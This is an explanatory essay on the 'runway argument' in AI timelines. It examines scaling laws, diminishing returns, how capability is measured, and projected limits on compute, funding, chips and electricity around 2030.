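# Diminishing Returns and the Runway Argument in AI Timelines

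## What the runway argument says

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Many of these forecasts start from AI's rapid improvement over more than a decade and conclude that a few more years of it would produce very capable machines. The runway argument is about how long this trend can continue. Its proponents hold that AI improves fast because companies keep multiplying the resources they put into one general method, and that they can't keep doing this forever. By the time they stop, the proponents argue, either AI will be good enough to drive its own progress or progress will slow, possibly for a long time.

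A paradigm is a general method that a field improves mainly by extending it. The current one is training ever larger language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data. Its runway is the further progress it can deliver before its inputs stop growing quickly or its returns become too small to justify the expense. If the runway ends before the field reaches the goal, progress stalls until a successor paradigm restores it.

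Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known wording in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his long essay Situational Awareness. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations and warned that it relies on a lot of speculation. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a more cautious version of the case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Put as numbered steps, what they share is roughly this:

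1. AI progress comes from a few drivers, each a separate source of gains within the paradigm.
2. To keep yielding steady gains, each driver needs inputs (computation, data, money, researchers) that grow exponentially, by some constant multiple every year.
3. The inputs cannot keep growing at that pace much beyond a certain date, which both authors put somewhere around 2030.
4. So either AI passes a capability threshold before that date, or progress slows until a successor appears.

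The last clause is stronger than anything Todd claims, and the gap matters.

### The drivers

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. A neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, predicts missing pieces of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions, trillions of times over. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles, and training reinforces the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. A third driver of progress, inference scaling, spends more computation when somebody uses the model, for instance by letting it produce an hour's worth of reasoning text instead of a minute's. The fourth is better algorithms, which achieve more with the same amount of computation.

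Todd's 80,000 Hours article divides the drivers slightly differently. His fourth is agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model a memory, tools and a loop in which to pursue a goal, and he treats computation and algorithmic research as the two inputs that underlie all the drivers. Aschenbrenner's category "unhobbling" covers fixes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it work through a problem step by step before it answers.

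Which drivers are on the list matters less than whether new ones can be added. Todd points out that when pretraining looked close to running out in 2024, reinforcement learning for reasoning took over, and he expects at least one further driver by 2030. A new driver lengthens the runway, so anyone who predicts when it will end has to account for drivers that researchers haven't found yet.

### What exponential inputs buy

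The second premise has a mathematical basis. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their test loss, the average error in predicting text that the models had not seen. When the researchers split each compute budget optimally between model size and training, the loss followed a simple formula, a scaling law:

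$$L \propto C^{-a}, \qquad a \approx 0.05$$

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much.

These are diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, where each equal addition of input produces a smaller improvement than the last. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 cuts the loss by 11 percent. Adding another nine units, to reach 19, cuts it by about 3 percent. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord rearranged the formula to show that if accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy. He found a similar pattern in OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on hard high-school maths problems rises in a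 straight line, but the horizontal axes for both training and thinking time are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires a multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

One complication concerns what the 11 percent applies to. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula to the whole loss, as if enough compute could bring it to zero, although they noted that it must flatten out before then. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can remove that part. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) therefore separates an irreducible loss, an estimate of the randomness in the data itself, from the reducible loss above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

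$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-a}$$

The first term is the floor, and only the second shrinks with compute. Fitting the law with a floor gives a different exponent than fitting it without one, so the figures of 11 percent and a million apply only to the version that treats all of the error as reducible. *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. The law is not guaranteed to hold at untested scales.

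Effective compute accounts for algorithmic progress by multiplying training computation by the gain in how efficiently algorithms use it. By Todd's figures, training runs use about 4 times as much computation each year and algorithms use it about 3 times as efficiently, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. Aschenbrenner gets nearly the same total by adding half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year from hardware and spending to another half from algorithms. The measure has limits, and Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale. Ord observes that better algorithms lower the whole cost curve without changing its shape, so the next improvement still requires multiplying resources.

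Put the growth rate and the formula together and the second premise follows. If effective compute grows by a constant multiple every year, the loss falls by a constant percentage every year, and progress looks steady to anyone watching the calendar. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly fall in loss | Years to halve the loss |
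|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | about 12% | between 5 and 6 |
| 4-fold | about 7% | 10 |
| 2-fold | about 3% | 20 |

The rows use the same formula and differ only in how fast the input grows. That difference alone changes the halving time from five or six years to twenty.

Loss is a technical quantity, but forecasters care about what models can do. The debate often uses two measures of this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The evaluation group METR maintains the standard version. According to Todd's account of its results, GPT-2 (2019) managed tasks that take people a few seconds, GPT-4 (2023) a few minutes, and the best models of September 2026 more than 16 hours, or about three hours at 80 percent reliability. The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),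 a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI derives from many standard tests, or benchmarks. It lets forecasters compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. Neither measure has to change at the same rate as loss, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can complete.

### The fork around 2030

Aschenbrenner argues that the inputs will stop growing so fast because much of their recent growth is a one-time gain. A million dollars was once an outrageous sum to spend on a model. He expects computing clusters to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which spending can rise little faster than the economy. Chipmakers have redesigned their products for AI, which they can do only once, and before long most of the suitable technical talent will already be working in the field. Todd reaches a similar date by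 looking at chip factories, electricity and the supply of researchers.

The threshold in the fourth premise is the ability to keep progress going after those gains run out. For Aschenbrenner, that means models that can do the work of an AI researcher, since millions of copies could then continue the search for better algorithms. For Todd, models must earn enough revenue to fund the next round of training before it becomes unaffordable, and they must start contributing to research before the supply of human researchers runs out. The revenue condition is much easier to meet than building AGI, because a product that people will pay for is enough to fund another round, at least until chips or power become the limit.

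If AI has not reached the threshold when the runway ends, the argument's four premises don't establish that the field must wait for a new paradigm. Todd writes that progress "won't suddenly halt". He thinks that if growth in both computing power and the research workforce slows dramatically, what used to take two years might take five to seven. AI could still reach the threshold at that pace. To conclude that a new paradigm is needed, one must also assume either that the threshold is too many orders of magnitude away to reach in a reasonable time at the reduced pace, or that extra inputs will at some point produce almost no progress. Someone who thinks AI will be one order of magnitude short in 2030 should expect a delay of some years and no need for a new paradigm.

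### Why it cuts both ways

The runway argument supports both expecting AGI soon and expecting the current boom to fizzle, though people often encounter it as a case for only one of these. Aschenbrenner explains the logic in an addendum to the Situational Awareness chapter under the heading "It's this decade or bust". He used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on AGI arriving in one decade. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be over how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI requires, not how many years it will take.

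A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much more effective compute AGI needs and spreads the probability evenly over the next 20 orders of magnitude, 5 percent to each. Aschenbrenner estimated growth of about five orders of magnitude in four years, which gives this forecaster a 25 percent chance of AGI in that period. Suppose the same pace holds for four more years, AGI still hasn't come, and growth then drops to one order of magnitude every four years. The first ten orders of magnitude held half of the original probability, so the next one carries 5 of the remaining 50 points, and the chance of AGI over the following four years is 10 percent. The forecaster's only bad news about AI is that ten orders of magnitude weren't enough, and the yearly chance fell mostly because effective compute was growing more slowly.

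So a person can hold that the most likely date for AGI is within a few years and also that, if it doesn't come by then, "it might be a long way out", as Aschenbrenner puts it. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date, when AGI is equally likely to come before or after, and claims only that the most likely year should be around the end of this decade. Todd likewise expects the yearly probability to drop substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032.

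The toy forecaster's one large assumption is that AGI lies somewhere along the scale of effective compute. A sceptic who thinks language models will never reach AGI, however large they get, has no reason to assign a 5 percent probability to each order of magnitude. For that sceptic, the boom years matter only because spending in those years also funds the search for other methods, and that search will slow too when funding and chip supply stop growing so fast.

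### Inputs that stop growing and inputs that stop paying

The phrase "running out of runway" covers two different claims, and writers on both sides switch between them. One is that the inputs to AI development will stop growing because there won't be enough chips, electricity, money or trained people. The other is that another tenfold increase in inputs, even if somebody can afford it, will produce much less progress than the last one did.

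Either could be true without the other. If chip production hits a ceiling while the scaling law holds, progress slows but continues, and more factories would restore its speed. Aschenbrenner's "data wall" is the opposite case. He cites research suggesting that models gain almost nothing from further repetition once they have seen the same text about 16 times, so a company with limitless computing power but no fresh data would plateau. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same pattern on a small scale. Performance improved predictably while model size and data grew together, but returns diminished when either was held fixed. Getting past the data wall requires a different source of data or a different way of learning from it, rather than more factories.

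The two claims can also be checked against different evidence. A shortage of inputs limits how much compute companies manage to use, while failing returns reduce how much each order of magnitude of compute improves the results. The two problems can reinforce each other, since investors who see poor returns will stop funding growth, and this is probably why people often confuse the claims. But Aschenbrenner and Todd's case for a slowdown around 2030 rests mainly on limited supply, and evidence that chips are getting scarce doesn't show that the method has stopped working.

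Another weakness is that the evidence for diminishing returns is often just the scaling law. Returns to compute were already diminishing severely in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published an exponent of 0.05, before GPT-3 appeared. Ord calculates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the previous model, and each was a noticeable leap. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that developers had halved the error by using a million times the compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 percent, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90 percent. Records had already passed those figures by the time of the report, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

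Returns also diminished in this way throughout the years of fast progress, so the fact that they are diminishing now doesn't show how close the paradigm is to its end. It does explain why the argument focuses on inputs. If steady gains require multiplying the inputs, gains will slow when the multiplying stops. Ord thinks that two more halvings of the error, each requiring a millionfold increase in inputs, would probably be "game over". Evidence that the returns themselves are giving out would have to show a change in the relationship between inputs and performance, such as a smaller exponent, a loss approaching its floor, or a tenfold increase in inputs that adds visibly less capability than earlier ones did.

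## Deciding which method is in question and what counts as a return

Before looking at the data, anyone searching for such a change has to decide which method they think is running out and what they mean by saying it has stalled. People often disagree about whether AI has hit a wall only because they made these decisions differently, and more data won't settle that disagreement. The choice of measure also matters, because it can make the same models look as if they are improving steadily or explosively.

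### Methods inside methods

One paradigm can contain another. Today's language models, which combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, are one use of the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. The transformer belongs to deep learning, the practice of training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander drew this history as a family tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He dates neural networks to the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. He dates chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and models that reason at length before answering to 2024. When somebody says that AGI needs a new paradigm, Alexander asks how far back on the tree AGI would branch off from today's models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural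 networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning.

How broadly the method is defined matters because returns to pretraining can diminish while language models as a whole keep improving. Epoch AI separates reasoning models from the rest and tracks the record ECI score in each group. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the overall record has risen by 14 points a year, while the record for non-reasoning models rose by only 6. The last non-reasoning model to set a record in its group was GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 in February 2025. Claude Fable 5, a reasoning model, reached 162.5 in June 2026. A forecaster who followed only non-reasoning models would have seen slow progress and then no new records, even though Epoch AI estimates that progress in the best language models of any kind sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15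 afterwards.

Every reasoning model starts as a pretrained model, and better pretraining can raise both records, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But it does show why "pretraining is slowing" and "language models are slowing" need separate evidence.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are probably the two best-known sceptics of scaling, but their criticisms differ in scope. LeCun criticises the focus on language models but still works within deep learning. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", and NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises his complaint as being about the heavy emphasis on large language models and similar approaches. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't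 enough*, his alternative is a neural network that compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions at that level, rather than predicting the exact next word or pixel. He hopes that such a network will learn how the world behaves well enough to plan actions in it.

Marcus thinks deep learning itself lacks something AGI needs. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* he calls for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, and for systems that represent the world and its causes. Alexander reads him as expecting AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he calls language models useful. If Marcus is right about deep learning, LeCun's replacement may well fall short too, unless it adds some of what deep learning lacks.

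David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, is harder to classify. Transformer reports that his new company wants to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience, without imitating human data. That would drop pretraining and keep reinforcement learning, which is already one of the current paradigm's drivers. If Silver succeeds, some people will call the result a successor, and others will call it the current paradigm without one of its drivers. Whether a forecast that "the paradigm will end by 2030" comes true will then depend on who judges it.

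If the method is defined narrowly, its exhaustion is easy to find but not very informative, since the field may already have something else to scale. If the method is deep learning as a whole, exhaustion would matter enormously but be almost impossible to observe, because nearly any new idea that uses a neural network counts as more of the same. The useful choice for the runway argument is the narrowest method whose exhaustion would leave the field with nothing ready to take over. In 2024 that method wasn't pretraining. The wait for a replacement also depends on how broadly the method is defined, and Alexander estimates a longer wait to replace deep learning than to replace the transformer.

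### What "stalled" refers to

Toby Ord opens his essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by announcing that the most important trend in modern AI has come to an end. Critics objected that the scaling laws still held. Ord replied that he mostly agreed with them, and that the dispute had run three things together:

- **The scaling law.** Does error in predicting text still fall with compute along the fitted curve?
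- **The growth of training compute.** How fast does the compute that companies use to pretrain their best models rise each year?
- **The practical value of scaling.** How much more useful does a model become with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute?

Ord thinks the scaling law may well hold without any deviation. But he claims that yearly growth in pretraining compute has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase is now less valuable. He suggests that the value dropped because companies had already trained on all the books and could only add poorer material, such as Reddit comments. A model can get steadily better at predicting Reddit comments, in line with the scaling law, without becoming much more useful.

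Ord's evidence comes from particular models. Almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice GPT-4's training compute. The company built GPT-4.5 with about ten times GPT-4's compute, but was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it. xAI scaled further than anyone, yet Ord ranked its model about fifth. These cases don't isolate the value of compute very well, since xAI could have had weaker data or methods. Large models are also expensive to run, which gives a company a reason to withdraw one even if it is better. Ord counts that expense as part of the explanation for the stall.

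Ord concludes that pretraining's contribution to AI progress has roughly halved. The slower growth of compute alone could explain this. Growth fell from tenfold a year, which is one order of magnitude, to threefold, which is a little under half of one, so the yearly contribution would halve even if each tenfold increase were as valuable as before. If that value has fallen too, the total loss should be more than half. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate therefore has good reason to believe that compute growth slowed, but much weaker reason to believe that each tenfold increase became less valuable.

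The remedies also differ. More money and chips would fix slow growth in compute but would do little about falling practical value, which calls for better data or a different kind of training. Ord leaves open whether the slump in pretraining is temporary.

### One set of scores, two pictures

The best models' ECI scores have recently risen in a nearly straight line over time, while their time horizons, measured in hours, curve steeply upwards. People share both charts as summaries of AI progress, and the two are mathematically nearly the same even though they seem to contradict each other.

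Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores. Because different models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the C values of two models can be compared even if the models didn't take the same tests.

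Ho and colleagues then compared C with METR's time horizons and found that C rises in step with the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85, meaning that a straight line accounts for about 85 percent of the variation. With the horizon H in minutes, the line becomes

$$H = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies H by a fixed factor. If ECI rises about 15 points a year and the horizon doubles about every four months, or three times a year, each doubling corresponds to about 5 ECI points. Epoch AI gives the same rough figure for the time when it launched the index. The formula gives about 4.5, since a doubling takes 0.19 units of C and the 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 cover 0.84 units.

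Applied to four models, with C rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, the formula gives these horizons:

| Model | C | In ECI points | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 8 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 2.28 | 141 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 150 | 3 hours |

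The index rises 11 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, then 9 points in the nearly eight months from o1 to GPT-5, which looks like a slowdown. Measured by time horizon, the first step adds 38 minutes and the second adds 135, which looks like a takeoff. Both impressions rest on the same information, because the horizons are calculated directly from the index scores. Epoch AI avoids this mismatch in its own trend analysis by taking the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting a trend.

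How quickly returns diminish depends on the measure in the same way. In a toy case, all progress comes from effective compute, and each year effective compute grows 12-fold (Todd's figure), the ECI rises 15 points and the horizon grows eightfold. The starting point is one unit of effective compute and a horizon of one hour. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds about 14 points to the ECI and nearly 6 hours to the horizon. Going from 10 to 19 adds about 4 points and nearly 5 hours. The return on nine more units therefore falls by almost three quarters when measured by the ECI, but by less than a fifth when measured by the horizon.

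### Whether capability has a scale at all

There is a good argument that the question of which picture is right has no answer, because general capability has no natural unit. Seismologists can describe an earthquake by its magnitude or by the energy it released, and they can convert between the two because energy is a physical quantity. Nobody has found a corresponding quantity for capability. The ECI gets its equal steps from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark with α set to 1, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts for as much as a rise from 73 to 88. A somewhat different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them, which might make a modest bend in the trend appear or disappear. Epoch AI holds that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but cautions that other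 things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

Time horizon has real units, but it gives strange results as a measure of capability. METR estimated about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. If each hour counts as an equal gain, those ten weeks added more capability than the whole previous history of AI, while the gain on the ECI was 5 points. Treating equal multiples as equal gains doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

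The reply is that nobody needs a scale for capability in the abstract, because task length and money are quantities people already care about. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the case for task length by pointing out that employers often pay for labour by the hour. They also show how shrinking gains on short tasks can turn into growing gains on long ones. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete half the time is

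$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model with 90 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of between 6 and 7 steps without an error. At 99 percent accuracy the length is 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it is 693. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent is a tenth the size of the one before it, yet it also multiplies the length by about ten. On a benchmark of single steps, the model would appear to have nearly stopped improving.

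Sinha and colleagues found that real models break the formula's assumptions. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning even the best in the main comparison fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the models' own mistakes accumulated in their context. Larger models lasted longer, though, and models that reason before answering weren't affected by their earlier mistakes. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. Adding up numbers is very different from paid work, so the experiment supports the mechanism but not any estimate of economic value.

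This reply is mostly right for the runway argument. The argument's threshold is that AI earns enough to fund its next round of training and does enough research to keep progress going. Neither condition requires a true scale of intelligence. Revenue measures the funding condition directly. Task length is a looser guide to the research condition, because METR's tasks are self-contained, automatically scored software problems, and a system that finishes an eight-hour test task can't necessarily do a researcher's day of work.

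### A claim that can be tested

Hoffmann's interview with Marcus, *Not on the Best Path*, opens with a summary of his view that large language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". Taken alone, the phrase names a level and implies a date. It doesn't specify a sense of stalling or a measure, so a critic can cite the scaling law in its support and a defender can cite the time horizon against it. A testable version fills in every blank:

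> By [date], [level] will have stalled in the sense of [scaling law, compute growth or practical value], because [measure] will have fallen short of [threshold].

For pretraining, a sceptic could start by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute and scores 11 points higher on the ECI. The sceptic could then predict that, by the end of 2027, a non-reasoning model pretrained with ten times GPT-4.5's compute will score less than 5 points above it. This threshold favours pretraining, because two years of better algorithms contributed to the 11-point gain, and better algorithms would help the new model too. If no company trains such a model by then, the prediction about practical value remains untested, and the sceptic has evidence only about the growth of compute.

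## Counting the inputs that are left

A model with ten times GPT-4.5's compute is already feasible. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated that GPT-4.5 took about 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to pretrain, and that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 for a run of 4 × 10^27. It is harder to judge how many more tenfold increases will follow. Each one takes money, chips, electricity, building time, data and people, and some of these will run short sooner than others.

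### Repeating this decade's growth

Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, asked how long the field would need to repeat the growth in compute that it is getting this decade. He started from the largest training systems, meaning the chips that a company uses together to train one model:

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | not estimated |
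| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | on trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed of the largest system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. If that pace lasts until 2028, the total over six years is 3.55^6, which is about 2,000. Two things produce the growth. Each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation every year, and the cost of the largest system rises about 2.35 times a year. (The two multiply to slightly less than 3.55 because Nesov took them from 2024 to 2026 only.)

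The second factor can't last. At the same rate of increase a training system would cost $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has crossed enough capability thresholds by then. Once companies stop spending more on each system, only the 1.4 remains. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 2000}{\ln g}$$

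years. With g = 1.4 that comes to 22.6 years, so growth that took six years the first time would last from 2028 until about 2050.

Discussion under the essay moved the projected date earlier. One commenter guessed that chip production would grow 1.3 times a year and performance per unit of chip area 1.2 times, which together give 1.56. Nesov then reached nearly the same rate from spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI spending grows threefold from $140 billion over a similar period, and a training system can absorb two years of spending, the largest system of 2050 would cost $840 billion. That is six times the 2028 figure, which saves about five years of growth at 1.4 times a year. Spending would then grow about 1.1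 times a year and price-performance 1.4 times, for a combined rate of about 1.55. At that rate, the formula gives 17.3 years for the second 2,000-fold increase, which would arrive around 2045.

The agreement is weak evidence, since both people were guessing about decades for which nobody has data. One commenter pointed out that competition could erode the large margins of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, but Nesov calculated that removing them would save less than three years. Another pointed out that chips improve because chipmakers spend heavily on research, so if their sales level off, the 1.4 may shrink as well. Nesov treats it as a starting point to adjust from. He expects a crash in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower base, rather than smooth growth at 1.55. He doesn't particularly expect the whole scenario, which requires reinforcement learning to disappoint and nothing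 else transformative to turn up for two decades.

### Whether the money keeps growing

The scenario also requires that AI has not become a "transformative commercial success" by about 2029. The essay doesn't define the phrase, but a comment beneath it suggests a way to measure commercial success. Judging by today's technology giants, a product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world earns something like $100 billion a year, while one that can do people's jobs competes for a share of the global labour market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars.

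Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 to list its shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It had been $10 billion lower a month earlier.

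Figures for OpenAI are much less reliable. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources. Its figure is also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' estimate that the whole frontier industry's revenue is around $100 billion a year, having grown threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of September and OpenAI's $70 billion would already total $141 billion. One of the two estimates is probably wrong, or they count different things.

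So Anthropic alone is close to the yardstick for a mildly useful product, three years before Nesov's deadline, but it is still far from affording a $770 billion training system. Spread over two years, such a system costs $385 billion a year, nearly five times Anthropic's October run rate, and the company has to spend much of its revenue on serving customers. If it could put a third of its revenue into the system, revenue would have to rise about 14-fold, which would take two and a half years of tripling annually. Anthropic could then afford the system in the spring of 2029, just in time, if a company of that size can keep tripling its revenue.

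Anthropic roughly covers its costs at today's scale, but it depends on investors for anything much larger. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge that arose because the company's valuation went up. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. According to *Anthropic Starts Marketing Shares Ahead of IPO* (Investing News Network, 2026), it made an operating profit in the second quarter and then lost $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing capacity under short-term contracts. Investors put in $107 billion at the November listing, including a private sale of shares.

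Much of the hardware belongs to four larger companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. It came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier. The companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, including $220 billion by Amazon. That is more than the $140 billion Nesov called "borderline plausible" for a single training system in 2028, although Amazon's spending covers many data centres and the rest of its business.

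But the companies are running out of their own cash to spend. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45 billion in the third quarter, down from $36 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft's was still positive. Bank of America, cited in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short. If that estimate covers roughly the same companies, spending would grow about 1.6-fold. With a 1.4-fold gain in price-performance, total compute would grow about 2.2-fold, well below 3.55, even though the forecast is for a year in which the boom continues.

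Growth that depends on borrowing and share sales can also stop abruptly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a global sell-off in technology shares as investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off quickly. Customers are buying AI faster than in Nesov's pessimistic case, but investment is already so large that its continued growth requires several more years of very rapid revenue growth.

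### Chips and electricity

Even unlimited money can't buy more compute than chipmakers can produce. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones, so AI could grow by taking a larger share of existing factories. A commenter on Nesov's essay in 2025 put AI's share of the most advanced production at 5–10 percent. 80,000 Hours put it at around half in October 2026. The two estimates may use different measures of capacity, but with around half already taken, one more doubling would use up the rest. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, or fabs.

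New fabs need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced ones. Drawing partly on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, 80,000 Hours suggests that ASML at full capacity might support growth of only 20 percent a year in world chip production from 2029. If each chip also gets 30 percent more efficient every year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, a year, whereas total AI compute currently grows about threefold a year.

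That is almost exactly the rate Nesov and his commenter settled on, but here the cause is a shortage of machines. This weakens the case that commercial success will keep the trend going, since a company with a trillion dollars of revenue could still be unable to buy enough chips. The main reply is that the chip industry has invested little so far. TSMC's capital spending over the last five years was $150 billion, about as much as the four large technology companies now spend in two months. With trillions in AI revenue to draw on, TSMC could build far more capacity. That would take years, however, so it would increase chip supply more in the mid-2030s than in 2030.

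Electricity looks like a softer limit. 80,000 Hours calculates that, at the current level of chip sales, AI will use 4 percent or more of US electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase would take it to 40 percent or more. For 2028, RAND, a research organisation, projects a need of 117 gigawatts, or 8.4 percent of US supply, while estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis fall between 3.5 and 5 percent. In a comment on Nesov's essay, the trend for a single company's largest site runs from 1 gigawatt in 2026 to 5 gigawatts in 2028, growth of about 2.2 times a year. The commenter thought 2 gigawatts more likely for 2028, based on the plans companies had announced in 2025.

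Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies can pay two or three times the usual price for it. Those prices should make it profitable to build generators and use sites that otherwise wouldn't be worth it. Regulation and a shortage of skilled workers can still delay power plants for years, so electricity is more likely to slow AI's growth than to stop it.

### How long it takes to build

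Epoch AI argues that these delays are enough to slow the growth of compute even when companies can afford it. Larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

| Company's investment in compute | What it has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
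| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a fab | 2 years |
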